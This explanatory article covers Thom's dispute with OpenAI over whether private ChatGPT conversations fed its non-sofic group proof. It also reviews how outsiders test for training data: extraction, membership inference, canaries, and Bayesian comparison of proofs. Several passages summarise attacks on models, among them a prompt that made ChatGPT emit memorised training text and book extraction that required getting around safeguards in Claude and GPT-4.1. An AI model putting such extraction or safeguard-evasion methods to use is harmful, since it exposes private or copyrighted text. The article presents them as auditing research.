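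Alekseev and Thom (2026), in *Centralizers of sofic approximations of Kazhdan groups*, give the exact definition. The distance between two shuffles σ and τ of n cards is the share of cards that they send to different places:

d(σ, τ) = (number of cards x with σ(x) ≠ τ(x)) / n

A sofic approximation assigns a shuffle θ(g) to every element g of the group. As the decks grow, d(θ(gh), θ(g)θ(h)) must approach 0, which means that combining θ(g) and θ(h) sends nearly every card to the same place as θ(gh). If g is not the identity (the operation that does nothing), θ(g) must also move nearly every card. Without this second condition, assigning every element the shuffle that leaves the deck unchanged would satisfy the definition.

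The whole numbers under addition are an easy example. Each number k corresponds to shifting every card k places around the deck. The shifts add up exactly as the numbers do, and the shift for a nonzero k moves every card if the deck has more than |k| cards.

Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea of sofic groups in 1999, and Benjamin Weiss then asked whether every countable group is sofic. For more than 25 years nobody found one that wasn't. Mathematicians cared partly because Gábor Elek and Endre Szabó had proved several famous conjectures for all sofic groups, so a "yes" to Weiss's question would have proved them for every countable group.

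The answer is no. Weisstein's *Soficity Conjecture* explains that OpenAI's example consists of the invertible elements of the binary Leavitt algebra. This is a system with addition and multiplication in which a two-by-two matrix of elements behaves exactly like a single element, so a group built from the algebra can contain smaller copies of itself.

### What the proof took from earlier papers

The proof assumes that the group is sofic and derives a contradiction. It starts with a 2016 theorem by Kun about groups with Kazhdan's property (T), a technical form of rigidity. If shuffles approximate such a group, then after a negligible correction the deck splits into separate piles, each of which is an expander. The shuffles keep every card in its pile but mix each pile well, which means that they move at least a fixed proportion of any set of up to half the pile's cards out of that set.

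Kun and Thom's 2019 theorem concerns a single expander and other shuffles that nearly commute with the group's shuffles, meaning that the order in which one applies them hardly matters. The group's shuffles carry few cards out of the set on which any two of these other shuffles agree. In an expander, this is only possible if that set contains almost no cards or almost all of them, so the two shuffles are either nearly identical or different almost everywhere. The shuffles therefore form well-separated clusters, which combine like the elements of a finite group.

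So any group that acts on the pile in this way, without disturbing the property (T) group, is "locally embeddable into finite groups", or LEF, which means that finite groups can copy any finite part of its multiplication table exactly. Thompson's group V is not LEF. It is infinite, defined by a finite list of rules, and simple, meaning that it has no simplified version except the trivial one. A finite group that copied enough of V's table would satisfy all the rules and give a non-trivial simplified version of V, which cannot exist.

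So if a larger group contains V and a property (T) group that commute with each other, the larger group looks like a good candidate for being non-sofic. But Kun's theorem produces many expanders, while Kun and Thom's theorem requires a single one. OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, which a model wrote after reading the original reasoning, illustrates the difficulty with two identical piles of cards. Swapping the piles commutes with any shuffle done the same way inside both, yet it moves every card out of its own pile.

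Astra's proof gets around this by using a larger group with elements that squeeze the property (T) group into a smaller copy of itself. The shuffle for such an element takes nearly every card to a pile at least about as large as the one it left. Since a shuffle only rearranges the cards, they can't all keep moving to larger piles. The larger group's shuffles divide the deck into broader expanders, and nearly all the cards in each must therefore be in piles of nearly equal size. To stop a few enormous piles from distorting the averages, the proof replaces a pile's size M with M/(M + m), where m is the median size. It then matches piles of nearly equal size with each other and selects one on which V acts. Kun and Thom's theorem then implies that V is LEF, which is false.

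In *A torsion-free non-sofic group*, Fournier-Facio (2026) tested how much each ingredient of the proof contributes by building another non-sofic group without the Leavitt algebra. He kept OpenAI's central proposition, which states when the squeezing argument works, and otherwise used only mathematics he had known on 30 July. He posted the first version on the evening of the announcement. The construction convinced him that the proposition was the main novelty, and that its statement was more original than its proof. He thought experts who knew the 2019 paper could probably have proved it, but "might not have thought of this statement". So if the chats gave the model anything decisive, it was probably a hint towards that statement.

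### "That did not happen"

In *On the existence of non-sofic groups*, a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, Thom (2026) writes that the result astonished him and that he was happy to see his work with Kun play a decisive part. But he complained to Bubeck and his OpenAI colleague Mark Sellke about the claim that there had been no progress for a decade. He could do this only because Sellke had sent him an early draft, since neither the paper nor the announcement gave contact details. Sellke agreed that the wording needed revision, and OpenAI withdrew the claim on 3 August.

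In the same email, Thom mentioned that he and a colleague in Dresden had used ChatGPT over the previous months to discuss "the expander matching problem" and extensions of the work with Kun. He asked whether this "was part of the training data or accessible to the reasoning process". Sellke's complete answer was "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen." Thom then wrote a paper with Kun that built on the new proof.

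Thom changed his mind about Sellke's answer in September, after reading that OpenAI had denied accessing Buckmaster and Alpöge's data but could not rule out an influence through training. He had asked about training and access separately, and could no longer tell whether Sellke had denied both or only access. He called the answer "materially misleading", whatever its intent. His earlier posts on the social network Mathstodon were harsher, and the headline of Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) went further, reporting that Thom said OpenAI had "lied to him". The Verge's *Mathematicians want proof OpenAI didn’t use their work* also covered the posts.

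Thom's complaint about the answer is fair whichever way Sellke meant it. If he meant only that the model had not read the chats while it worked, he did not answer whether OpenAI had trained on them. If he also meant to rule out training, he gave no reason for being so sure.

He also seems to have answered within about two days, because Thom says OpenAI changed the announcement as a result of the reply. That is very little time to search de-identified training data for one person's mathematics. Sellke might have known a simpler fact that ruled the chats out, for example that the company hadn't trained this model on any user conversations from 2026. OpenAI could have told Thom this without revealing anything about other users.

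But the reply is weak evidence in OpenAI's favour, and would be stronger if Sellke had explained what he had checked. His failure to support the denial is not evidence that the chats were used. Someone confident that OpenAI hadn't trained on them could easily have sent the same short reply to an angry email, perhaps without noticing that the email contained two questions.

### Did the model need the chats?

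Thom became suspicious because Astra had taken an unfashionable approach, making skilled and detailed use of the techniques he had recently been discussing with ChatGPT. Most specialists, he writes, saw more promise in methods based on quantum games, which had already been used to refute two related conjectures.

This justifies asking the question, but it is only weak evidence that the chats fed the proof. Kun's theorem and the 2019 paper were public, and Thom accepts that using them is no evidence of influence from his chats. Property (T) groups weren't an obscure place to look either, since Alekseev and Thom call some of them "a plausible place to look for a non-sofic group". Unpopular approaches are also less risky for AI models than for mathematicians. Fournier-Facio points out that models can "throw things at the wall and see what sticks", whereas a person might lose a year on such an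 approach.

The coincidence is also less surprising than it sounds. The few experts on any specialised technique naturally discuss it with chatbots, so when a model succeeds with that technique, there is a good chance that one of them has recently discussed it with the same company's product.

The phrase "expander matching problem" suggests a connection more strongly than the choice of route does. The Rényi Institute describes Astra's contribution as a new method for matching Kun's separate expander components, which sounds like the same subject. If Thom's chats contained unpublished progress on that step, the model could have learned something from them that isn't in the 2019 paper. But mathematicians can use similar names for different problems, and the chats don't appear to be public.

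Alekseev and Thom's paper is an example of the unpublished mathematics in Dresden at the time. They finished it in mid-July and circulated it among colleagues. They acknowledge using ChatGPT and Claude to help draft, edit and check parts of early versions. Thom doesn't name the colleague he mentions in his email, so it is only a guess that the chats concerned this paper.

The paper does deal with many expanders at once, and part of it also shows that nearly all the cards lie in piles of almost equal size, but its argument is different. Alekseev and Thom assume that the shuffles commuting with the group are "ergodic", which roughly means that they leave no substantial part of the deck separate from the rest. Astra's proof doesn't make this assumption and compares the piles by squeezing one group into itself. The Dresden paper also doesn't produce a non-sofic group. It still states that none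 is known, because Alekseev and Thom left the text unchanged after OpenAI's announcement.

On 7 August, Kun and Thom posted a more robust construction of non-sofic groups. According to Fournier-Facio, it builds on OpenAI's proposition and relies on Alekseev and Thom's new theorem. The unpublished work was therefore close enough to Astra's to be combined with it. But Astra's proof includes extra steps to isolate a single expander so that the 2019 theorem applies. The newer theorem describes all the expanders together, so a model that had learned it from the chats might well have used it instead. This is some evidence against an influence, though the model could still have picked up a smaller idea about comparing piles.

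Thom's reaction to the proof is stronger evidence against a large influence. He writes that he had long hoped the 2019 theory would have significant applications but "had not found the right setting in which it could be used so effectively". Scientific American reported that he praised the argument on the website MathOverflow, and he has not claimed that he found it first. He is therefore very unlikely to have typed the complete argument into ChatGPT. Buckmaster and Alpöge, by contrast, had a finished proof of a closely related theorem before OpenAI began its search.

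The dates allow for a partial influence. On 29 June, Thom switched off training on his chats, which should have protected his later chats but not his earlier ones. His colleague's settings are not publicly known. The proof existed by 31 July, when Fournier-Facio saw an early version, so OpenAI would have had to collect any relevant chats and train on them before then. That seems feasible for chats from the spring, but OpenAI has not disclosed when it stopped collecting data for the version of Astra that found the proof.

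Thom wants OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial, including the product and privacy settings, the datasets and checkpoints involved, and what it means by "de-identified data derived from" usage. He has continued to work with AI. In October he and a co-author announced another non-sofic group, and Weisstein notes that the construction began as an AI-generated argument, which Thom reworked. OpenAI had not publicly addressed his complaint by 10 September, according to Notebookcheck, and seems not to have done so since.

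## Can outsiders tell from a model's behaviour or its proofs what it was trained on?

OpenAI hasn't told Thom or Buckmaster how it knows what its models learned from, so they can examine only what anyone can observe, the text its models produce and the proofs it publishes. Researchers have three main tests for traces of training in a model's behaviour. They try to make the model reproduce a text, measure how well it predicts the text, or plant a random string in the text before training and look for signs of it later. Each test can work under the right conditions, but the two disputes meet few of them. Comparing proofs is easier, but a resemblance is often weaker evidence than it seems.

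### Getting a model to reproduce a text

In the first test, called extraction, a researcher usually takes 100 tokens from a document, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it reproduces the other 50 exactly. This requires only ordinary access to the model and a copy of the text, so people can run the test on their own drafts.

An exact match is strong evidence because most passages could continue in many ways. Two reasonable choices at each of 50 tokens give 2⁵⁰ possible continuations, or about a quadrillion. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough formula: if all plausible continuations are about equally likely, the chance of a false match is at most about the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. A match means little when there are few plausible continuations. A model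 can complete "1 2 3 4" or the textbook definition of a group without having seen any particular document, so a mathematician would get stronger evidence by testing sentences that nobody else would write.

The 50-token rule also has some practical support. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared large training datasets with news articles written after those datasets were complete. They found no shared passage longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations, and doubled that length to be safe.

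They then tested ChatGPT, which at first seemed to have memorised almost nothing, probably because post-training had taught it to answer like an assistant instead of continuing the text it received. A certain kind of prompt made it drop this behaviour, and for $200 the researchers recovered more than ten thousand memorised passages, which they confirmed against nine terabytes of public web text. The technique worked only on that model, and they gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing it. But the result shows that a chatbot can hold a lot of memorised text that it doesn't normally produce.

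Later commercial models have memorised whole books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts in 2025 to recover the first Harry Potter novel from four of them. The researchers extracted 95.8% of it nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, but only 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which stopped after the first chapter. They had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in Gemini or Grok. The settings differed between models, so the percentages aren't a ranking. Across the eleven in-copyright books they tried, most experiments recovered 10% or less.

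A famous novel is among the easiest texts to extract from a model, because the web contains many copies and quotations of it. A draft from a few private chats is much less likely to come out word for word, so failing to extract it is only weak evidence that the company didn't train on it. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) examined the 1,000 texts that a different test rated most likely to be in a small model's training data. The model had trained on 713 of them. Even the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

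A successful extraction also needs care. The author should use a new account, since ChatGPT can remember details from a user's earlier chats, and should check that the passage hasn't appeared online. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) recommends running the same procedure on text that the model can't have trained on. For a mathematician, this could be a similar draft that never left her computer. If the procedure seems to extract that text too, the procedure is flawed.

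### Measuring how well a model predicts a text

In membership inference, the tester feeds a text to the model and calculates the loss, without needing the model to write the text. The loss is the penalty used in pretraining, −log p, averaged over all tokens. Training on a text lowers the model's loss on it. But clichés and standard definitions have a low loss even in a document the model has never seen, so the tester compares the loss with the model's loss on similar unseen texts, or with the loss on the same text of a second model that didn't train on it.

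The true positive rate of such a test is the share of texts from the training data that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other texts that it wrongly flags. A stricter threshold lowers both rates. Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the probability that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

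The choice of comparison texts can make a test for training data look more accurate than it is. OpenAI's chatbots return text without the probabilities behind it, so Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, developed a test that needs only the text. They gave a model the first half of a passage, collected 50 continuations and measured how much these overlapped with the real second half. For GPT-4o, the test's AUC was 0.83 (0.5 is chance) when they compared old Wikipedia articles with articles written after the model's cutoff. It fell to 0.55 when they compared old and new versions of the same articles. Most of the apparent success probably came from differences in subject and date.

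Better access helps less than one might hope. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 small models, with up to a billion parameters, to compare how models behave with and without each text in the training data. When the models saw each text only once, as in realistic training, the AUC always stayed below 0.7.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, studied a situation closer to that of a single disputed draft. They assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to add to the training data. They then repeated one stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a fully open model, with the chosen documents included. For comparison, they used the official version of the model, which was trained on the same data in the same order but without these documents.

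Training on a document once raised the probability of each of its tokens by only about 2% on average. The test, which used the official model for comparison, had an AUC of 0.767. But at a false positive rate of 1%, it caught only 3.8% of the documents the model had trained on, and a refined version caught 8.8%. If 1 in 500 of the documents tested had been in the training data, more than 99% of the documents the basic test flagged would have been false alarms.

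Three of their other findings matter for mathematicians:

- Repetition helps a lot. At the same false positive rate, the test caught about 6% of the research papers that the model had seen once, 41% of those it had seen four times and 79% of those it had seen eight times. (The last two figures come from only about 100 pairs each.) A mathematician who pasted successive drafts into Codex for a year may therefore have left a clearer trace, unless the company removed near-duplicates.
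- Testing many documents together helps too. With 13 well-matched pairs, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on one document from each pair. They needed 87 pairs when they replaced the ideal comparison model with an earlier public checkpoint.
- Related documents also affect the result. Research papers that were in neither model's training data became easier to predict because the new model had trained on other papers. This shift was almost twice as large as the effect of training on the paper itself. So if a model has read many papers on fluid dynamics, it may predict Buckmaster's drafts unusually well without having seen them.

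The effect of a training text on a model can also fade. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 small models from scratch and showed some of them a short passage once, near the start. Fifty training steps later, the models that had seen a passage predicted it better than the others in every comparison. By the end, more than 9,000 steps later, the researchers could no longer detect a difference. For one of the two passages, the final measurement was too imprecise to detect even the original effect. But the result for the other passage still shows that a negative test doesn't prove that a model never saw a text.

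### Why this can't prove that a company used a text

Suppose a model has a strikingly low loss on a mathematician's draft. To accuse the company of training on it, she needs to know how often a loss that low would occur if the company had not. Zhang and colleagues argue that she can't find out. They define the false positive rate as the probability that the test would flag the draft if someone trained a model in the same way on the same data without the draft. Estimating this rate directly would require training such models, and an outsider lacks the data, the training method and the money.

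One could instead run the test on other texts that the model can't have seen, and count how many it flags. But these texts may differ from the draft in ways that affect the loss, as GPT-4o's drop from 0.83 to 0.55 illustrates. Even if they were perfectly matched, the result would be an average false-positive rate over many texts, and the model might predict this draft well for some reason other than having been trained on it.

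An author could also check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the version she typed into the chatbot than to alternative versions she kept to herself. Zhang and colleagues explain that this comparison can mislead, because publishing a text can change the rest of the training data. Even if J.K. Rowling had chosen the name "Harry Potter" over "Leo Osborne" at random, a model that had never trained on her books would assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability, because it had trained on reviews, fan fiction and Wikipedia.

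This last problem is smaller for a draft that stayed private, since nobody could have written about it. But mathematicians may share a draft's ideas in talks, emails to colleagues and related papers. The final version of a proof is also usually cleaner than earlier ones, which alone could lower the model's loss on it.

Zhang and colleagues' conclusion is about proof, and the test can still provide useful evidence. If a model's loss were much lower on dozens of private drafts than on dozens of similar drafts that the author never uploaded, that would be good reason to demand an explanation. But it would be hard to estimate a trustworthy error rate for this comparison, and a company could always reply that the drafts were easy to predict.

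### Planting a canary

A canary gets around this objection because the author creates the comparison herself. Before anyone can train on her draft, she picks a random string from a large set of possible strings and puts it in the text. Later, she ranks all the possible strings by the model's loss on them. If the model learned her string, it should be near the top, with one of the lowest losses. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced a measure of this called exposure:

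exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

For example, suppose she uses four characters, each drawn at random from an alphabet of 32 letters and digits. There are 32⁴ = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible strings. If her string ranks first, its exposure is 20 − 0 = 20, the highest possible. If it ranks 1,024th, the exposure is 20 − 10 = 10. If it ranks in the middle, at 524,288, the exposure is 20 − 19 = 1.

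The string's rank gives the false positive rate. If the model never saw her string, it is equally likely to end up anywhere in the ranking, because she chose it at random. The chance that it would come first by luck is 1 in 1,048,576, and the chance that it would be in the top 1,024 is 1 in 1,024. In general, an exposure of *e* has a false positive rate of 2⁻ᵉ. The randomness comes from her choice and not from the training, so this holds even for a badly trained or peculiar model, and nobody has to train a second one.

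Zhang and colleagues say this works only if the author chooses the string at random and the choice doesn't affect anything else in the training data. A theorem's title would be a poor canary because other people might repeat it. A meaningless string in a comment that only a machine will read is much better.

She also has to do this in advance. If she instead searches her old drafts for an odd phrase that the model predicts well, the calculation no longer applies, because she chose the phrase based on the model's response to it. To convince anyone else, she needs a dated record of the set she chose from.

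Canaries also have practical weaknesses. Ranking the strings requires their probabilities, which a chatbot doesn't usually provide. The author could instead try to get the model to write the string, but *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) notes that a model may not do so even if the string ranks first. A company's filters might also remove a random string before training because it looks like personal data or junk.

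*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, contains a 28-character canary string for detecting contamination. If a model outputs the string, it may have trained on the test, or someone may have pasted the test into the prompt. If the string doesn't appear, that is weak evidence that the model didn't train on the test, because a company might have used a paraphrase without the string.

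*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes a variant for private documents that a company might use in reinforcement learning. The auditor puts a random marker in a document and adds an instruction to the request that, if the document contains the marker, the answer should include a particular pattern, such as a series of emoji, after its first clause. A model trained on such exchanges might learn to respond to the marker with the pattern, which anyone could see in its answers without knowing the model's probabilities. Another option is a watermark, a slight statistical preference for certain words throughout a text. Zhang and colleagues report that a watermark is detectable when as little as 5% of the training text carries it, but one mathematician's chats would make up far less than that.

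### Why the tests fit these disputes badly

All of these tests require access to the model. Buckmaster couldn't query OpenAI's internal model, and Thom can use Astra but perhaps not the version that found the non-sofic group. Testing a public model could still be worthwhile. If GPT-6 Astra reproduced 50 unusual tokens from one of Buckmaster's unpublished drafts, OpenAI would almost certainly have trained at least one model on that draft. This wouldn't establish that the internal model had also learned from the draft, and a negative result would be even less informative.

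A second obstacle is lack of access to token probabilities, which Ahmed and colleagues couldn't get for any of the four commercial models they studied. Without them, membership inference has to rely on substitutes like the one that scored 0.55 on GPT-4o, and an author can't rank a canary's probability against those of similar strings. Neither Buckmaster nor Thom has said publicly that he planted a canary.

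The biggest difficulty is that these tests detect wording, whereas both disputes are about ideas. Banaei and colleagues tested what happens when only the form of a text changes. They trained the model on the LaTeX source of some papers (the code used to typeset them) and measured the effect on text taken from the PDFs of the same papers. The effect was only about a third as large as on the LaTeX source, though the estimate is rough. Practice problems or synthetic text derived from a draft might keep even less of its wording, so a later model could have learned the idea without showing familiarity with the author's sentences.

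A model may also have memorised a draft but found its proof in some other way. So even a perfect test of whether OpenAI trained on the drafts would not show whether the drafts helped the model find the proof.

### How much does a similar proof prove?

Comparing proofs at least gets at the ideas. If a model's proof resembles an unpublished draft, Bayes' rule gives the correct way to update on this:

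odds after seeing the match = odds before × (chance of a match if the model learned from the draft ÷ chance of a match if it didn't)

The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. Its denominator usually matters more than its numerator, though people who notice a striking resemblance tend to think about the numerator.

Suppose Maria Ortiz, our invented mathematician, has put a draft into a chatbot, and the company's next model proves her theorem. Using invented numbers, we think before reading the proof that there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that the model learned from her draft. If it did, we think there is an 80% chance that its proof takes the same route as hers. We then read the proof, and it takes the same route. The table shows how our conclusion depends on how likely the model was to take that route without learning from her draft.

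| Chance of the same route without the draft (invented) | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the model learned from the draft, after the match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 40 | 82% |
| 20% | 4 | 31% |
| 60% | 1.3 | 13% |

The same match is strong evidence in the first row and almost no evidence in the last. The result also depends on the starting probability. Starting at 1% instead of 10% would bring the first row's final probability to 29%.

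A case moves down the table if part of the argument was already published. If the first half of Ortiz's route is in a well-known paper, a model could easily have taken that half from the paper, so only a match in the second half is useful evidence. This means setting aside whatever the two proofs in the Navier–Stokes dispute share with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work, and setting aside the theorem from Thom's 2019 paper in the dispute over non-sofic groups. The useful evidence would be something the proofs share that was only in the private drafts or chats. Outsiders can't check for this until the mathematicians release dated copies.

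A large search has a similar effect. Suppose that only Ortiz's route works, and that each group of agents has a 2% chance of finding it without her draft. If the company runs 50 independent groups, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With her draft, success would be nearly certain. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.6 instead of 40, and our 10% rises only to 15%. Real groups of agents aren't independent, since they run the same model and may share findings, so 50 groups count for fewer than 50 separate attempts. But OpenAI used about 10,000 agents and says it gave them all four versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, and the public sees the version that worked.

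In this example, the only evidence that the model was trained on Ortiz's proof is that it succeeded at all. The resemblance between the two proofs is not further evidence, because any correct proof would have to take Ortiz's route.

People who compare a model's proof with an earlier draft can also mistake coincidences for evidence if they compare too many features. A 166-page proof has hundreds of features, such as its lemmas, estimates and choices of function. If each of 100 features had a 2% chance of matching the draft by coincidence, we should expect about two matches even if the model had never seen the draft. They would do better to list the draft's distinctive features before reading the model's proof.

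The most convincing match would be in something the mathematics doesn't require, such as an unnecessary assumption, a strange constant or a mistake. Suppose the model would have a 30% chance of repeating an error in Ortiz's draft if it had learned from the draft, and a 0.1% chance of making the same error otherwise. Finding the error in the model's proof would then have a likelihood ratio of 300, which would raise our 10% to 97%. Such an error would work much like an accidental canary. No one has publicly reported a match of this kind in either dispute.

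A difference between the proofs is also evidence. In the first row of the table, a different route would have lowered our estimate from 10% to about 2%. Anyone who would have counted a similar Euler proof against OpenAI should therefore give the company some credit if its method was different, as Bubeck says it was.

It is hard to estimate how likely the match would have been if the model had not been trained on the draft. As with the false positive rate in membership inference, measuring this properly would require a model trained without the text. Outsiders could get a rough idea by giving the problem to other strong models that finished training before the announcement, with web access turned off, and seeing which routes their answers take. Claude would be a doubtful choice for the Navier–Stokes case, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had used it on the same project. A Google model would probably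 be better, though it might be too weak to get far.

Neither dispute seems to belong in the first row if we consider only the proofs' broad strategies, since the official problem already allowed a force and Kun and Thom's theorem was public. Some finer detail of the proofs could still be much stronger evidence.

### Why not ask the model?

A model cannot reliably tell a user whether a draft they show it was in its training data, because it has no index of its training documents. A denial such as "I was not trained on your conversations" may be a reply it learned in post-training, and a leading question can elicit a "yes".

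Even a multiple-choice test often fails to show whether a model was trained on a particular text. Hallinan and colleagues tried an existing method that shows a model a real passage alongside paraphrases and asks it to pick out the original. The method worked quite well for GPT-3.5 on well-known books, with an AUC of about 0.85 for two of the three versions they tried, but it did no better than chance for GPT-4o on Wikipedia articles.

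A model's knowledge of a work is also weak evidence that it trained on the work itself. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but as Zhang and colleagues note, it could have learned enough to do so from the books' Wikipedia pages. A chatbot that can explain Buckmaster's method today may have learned about it from news reports.

The model's reasoning from the time of the discovery is more useful than an answer it gives afterwards. But an idea learned in training would probably appear in that reasoning with no sign of where it came from.

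## Can a discovery made with a closed model meet the standards of journals and mathematicians?

Outsiders can learn little by testing a model, so they depend on what its maker discloses. A journal can demand disclosure before it publishes a paper, and mathematicians can ask for it as a condition of working with a company. Readers can check the proof of a new theorem wherever it came from, so disclosure about the model matters less in that case. It matters more for a claim about how well a model does mathematics, because the evidence is the model's own performance.

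### Rerunning, repeating and checking

Scientists use "reproducible" to mean several things. In a 2019 report, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reserved the term for getting consistent results by rerunning the same computation with the original data and code. They used "replication" for a second team collecting its own data to answer the same question. Mathematicians can also check a proof without repeating the work that led to it.

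Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal balls, shows the difference between rerunning a calculation and verifying it. The proof, announced in 1998, relied on computer calculations too long for referees to check by hand. Anyone with Hales's programs could rerun them, but a rerun would repeat any mistake in the programs. The Annals of Mathematics published the proof in 2005 even though the referees could not certify all of it. In 2014, Hales and a large team removed the remaining doubt by finishing a formal proof that a computer could check step by step.

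Rerunning a discovery made with a closed model means giving the same checkpoint the same prompts and tools, which only the company can do. In a replication, another laboratory would train its own model on data it can vouch for and see whether that model also finds a proof. A replication would be much more useful in a dispute about training data, because if the first model had learned from somebody's draft, a rerun would benefit from that draft again. If a model trained without the draft also succeeded, the draft evidently wasn't necessary.

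Outsiders can usually only check the proof. Lean makes this easy, but it doesn't show where the ideas came from.

### What journals require

Nature has long required authors to make the data, materials, code and protocols behind a paper available to readers. Authors must disclose any restrictions to the editors when they submit, and the editors can accept these, for example to protect patients' privacy. Science also expects readers to have the data they need to assess a paper's conclusions, but it has made exceptions. In 2001 it published the company Celera's draft of the human genome, although Celera kept the sequence on its own website, under its own conditions, instead of in the public database that geneticists normally used.

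The journals wrote their first rules on generative AI mainly to cover chatbots that help authors write. In early 2023, both Nature and Science ruled that an AI program can't be an author. Nature asked authors to document their use of language models in the paper. Science at first banned text from such tools, then relaxed the ban that November if authors disclosed the tool, its version and the full prompt. Cambridge University Press, which publishes the mathematics journal Forum of Mathematics, Pi, adopted a similar policy in 2023. It requires authors to declare and explain their use of AI, and holds them accountable for the accuracy and originality of the work.

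None of those AI rules requires authors to disclose a tool's training data. An author who proves a theorem with ChatGPT's help can comply by naming the tool and describing how she used it. She could hardly disclose the training data, since she hasn't seen it.

The general rules on data could require more if an editor applied them strictly. Suppose OpenAI submitted a paper whose main conclusion was that its model can solve famous problems without help from unpublished work. The training data would then be part of the evidence, and a reviewer could reasonably ask to have it searched. But a journal can require this only for papers submitted to it, and OpenAI released its results of August, September and October itself.

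### AlphaFold 3

Nature faced this problem in May 2024, when it published a paper on AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs that predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. The paper included pseudocode, an outline of a program for human readers, but the companies released neither the working code nor the model's weights. Scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website that limited daily predictions and the kinds of molecule they could try. Roland Dunbrack, one of the paper's reviewers, said he had repeatedly asked for the code and not received it.

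More than a thousand scientists signed a letter objecting that Nature had not enforced its own policy. Nature replied in an editorial that its rules allow exceptions and that its editors had considered several factors, including the risk that someone might use the model to make biological weapons. It also argued that journals should engage with companies because much of the companies' research never appears in a journal. Google DeepMind promised to release the code within six months. It did so in November 2024 and let academics request the weights for non-commercial use. By then, Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery had released comparable models.

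The AlphaFold 3 case was almost the reverse of the disputes about OpenAI, because the code was missing but most of the training data was public. Most of the structures used for training came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with dated entries, and the paper gave a cutoff date. Critics could check whether a structure in the tests had been public before that date, and rivals could train similar models on the same archive. Outsiders have neither the code nor the data for the model that solved Navier–Stokes. The AlphaFold 3 case also shows that public pressure can get a company to release more, though Google DeepMind could release what the protesters wanted without exposing anyone's private work.

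### AlphaProof

In a less dramatic precedent from mathematics, Google DeepMind announced in July 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three problems from that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, complained to Scientific American that the methods took more than a year to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. He said of AI proofs in general, "We retreat behind closed doors because there is now a lot of commercial interest."

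Nature again published the paper on AlphaProof, in November 2025. The paper describes how the team translated about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million formal statements for the system to practise on. A competitor can learn a lot from this description, but in AI a year's delay makes it much less useful for judging what the best systems can do. The delay mattered less for the original claim, because AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean and the Olympiad problems were new, so their solutions could hardly have been in its training data. The same can't be assumed of problems that specialists have worked on for decades.

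### The Leiden Declaration

Alper, Barany and colleagues' *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), published on 2 June, was the first of three major statements by mathematicians that year. It grew out of a conference in Leiden with about 60 participants. Portegies convened the group that wrote it, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The group describes mathematical arguments as open to independent verification, and writes that understanding an argument, however hard it is to follow, should take "no proprietary knowledge or equipment".

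A proof by a closed model can meet that standard. Reading OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper takes a great deal of expertise, but no access to OpenAI's computers. The principle applies to understanding the finished argument, not to how the model found it.

Other parts of the declaration do concern sources. Its clearest statement on training data, that "material should not be used as training data without consent", appears in a recommendation to professional organisations about authors' rights. The same recommendation asks for publishing agreements that let authors opt out. Consent is the stronger requirement because it normally takes a "yes", while an opt-out treats silence as permission. The group wrote this mainly about published work. Requiring a "yes" for private chats would rule out training on them by default, which is the current setting for personal ChatGPT accounts.

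Alper and colleagues also want each paper to include a section disclosing the tools and computing resources used. They hold human authors responsible for correctness and citations, and say authors should actively look for the sources of an AI-generated idea. Authors who can't attribute the idea satisfactorily should say so in the paper. OpenAI could have followed that advice in September with one sentence in its Navier–Stokes paper, since it had already conceded in its announcement that it couldn't rule out an influence from user data.

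The declaration insists on peer-reviewed publication, with press releases and blog posts as a supplement, but it has no way to enforce this. It acknowledges that mathematicians do not have the say in companies' decisions that they have in academic policy.

### The Fields medallists' letter

Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published an open letter. Tao (2026) reproduces the letter in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* and says the signatories wrote it within about a week because they considered the matter urgent. By 18 September the letter had more than 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

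In the letter, the medallists mainly object to companies using open problems as a benchmark. A famous problem is valuable to mathematicians because solving it usually requires new ideas, which others then simplify and teach. Companies that rush to announce solutions leave no time to explain them properly or cite earlier work, and the medallists write that "this raises severe attribution and plagiarism questions."

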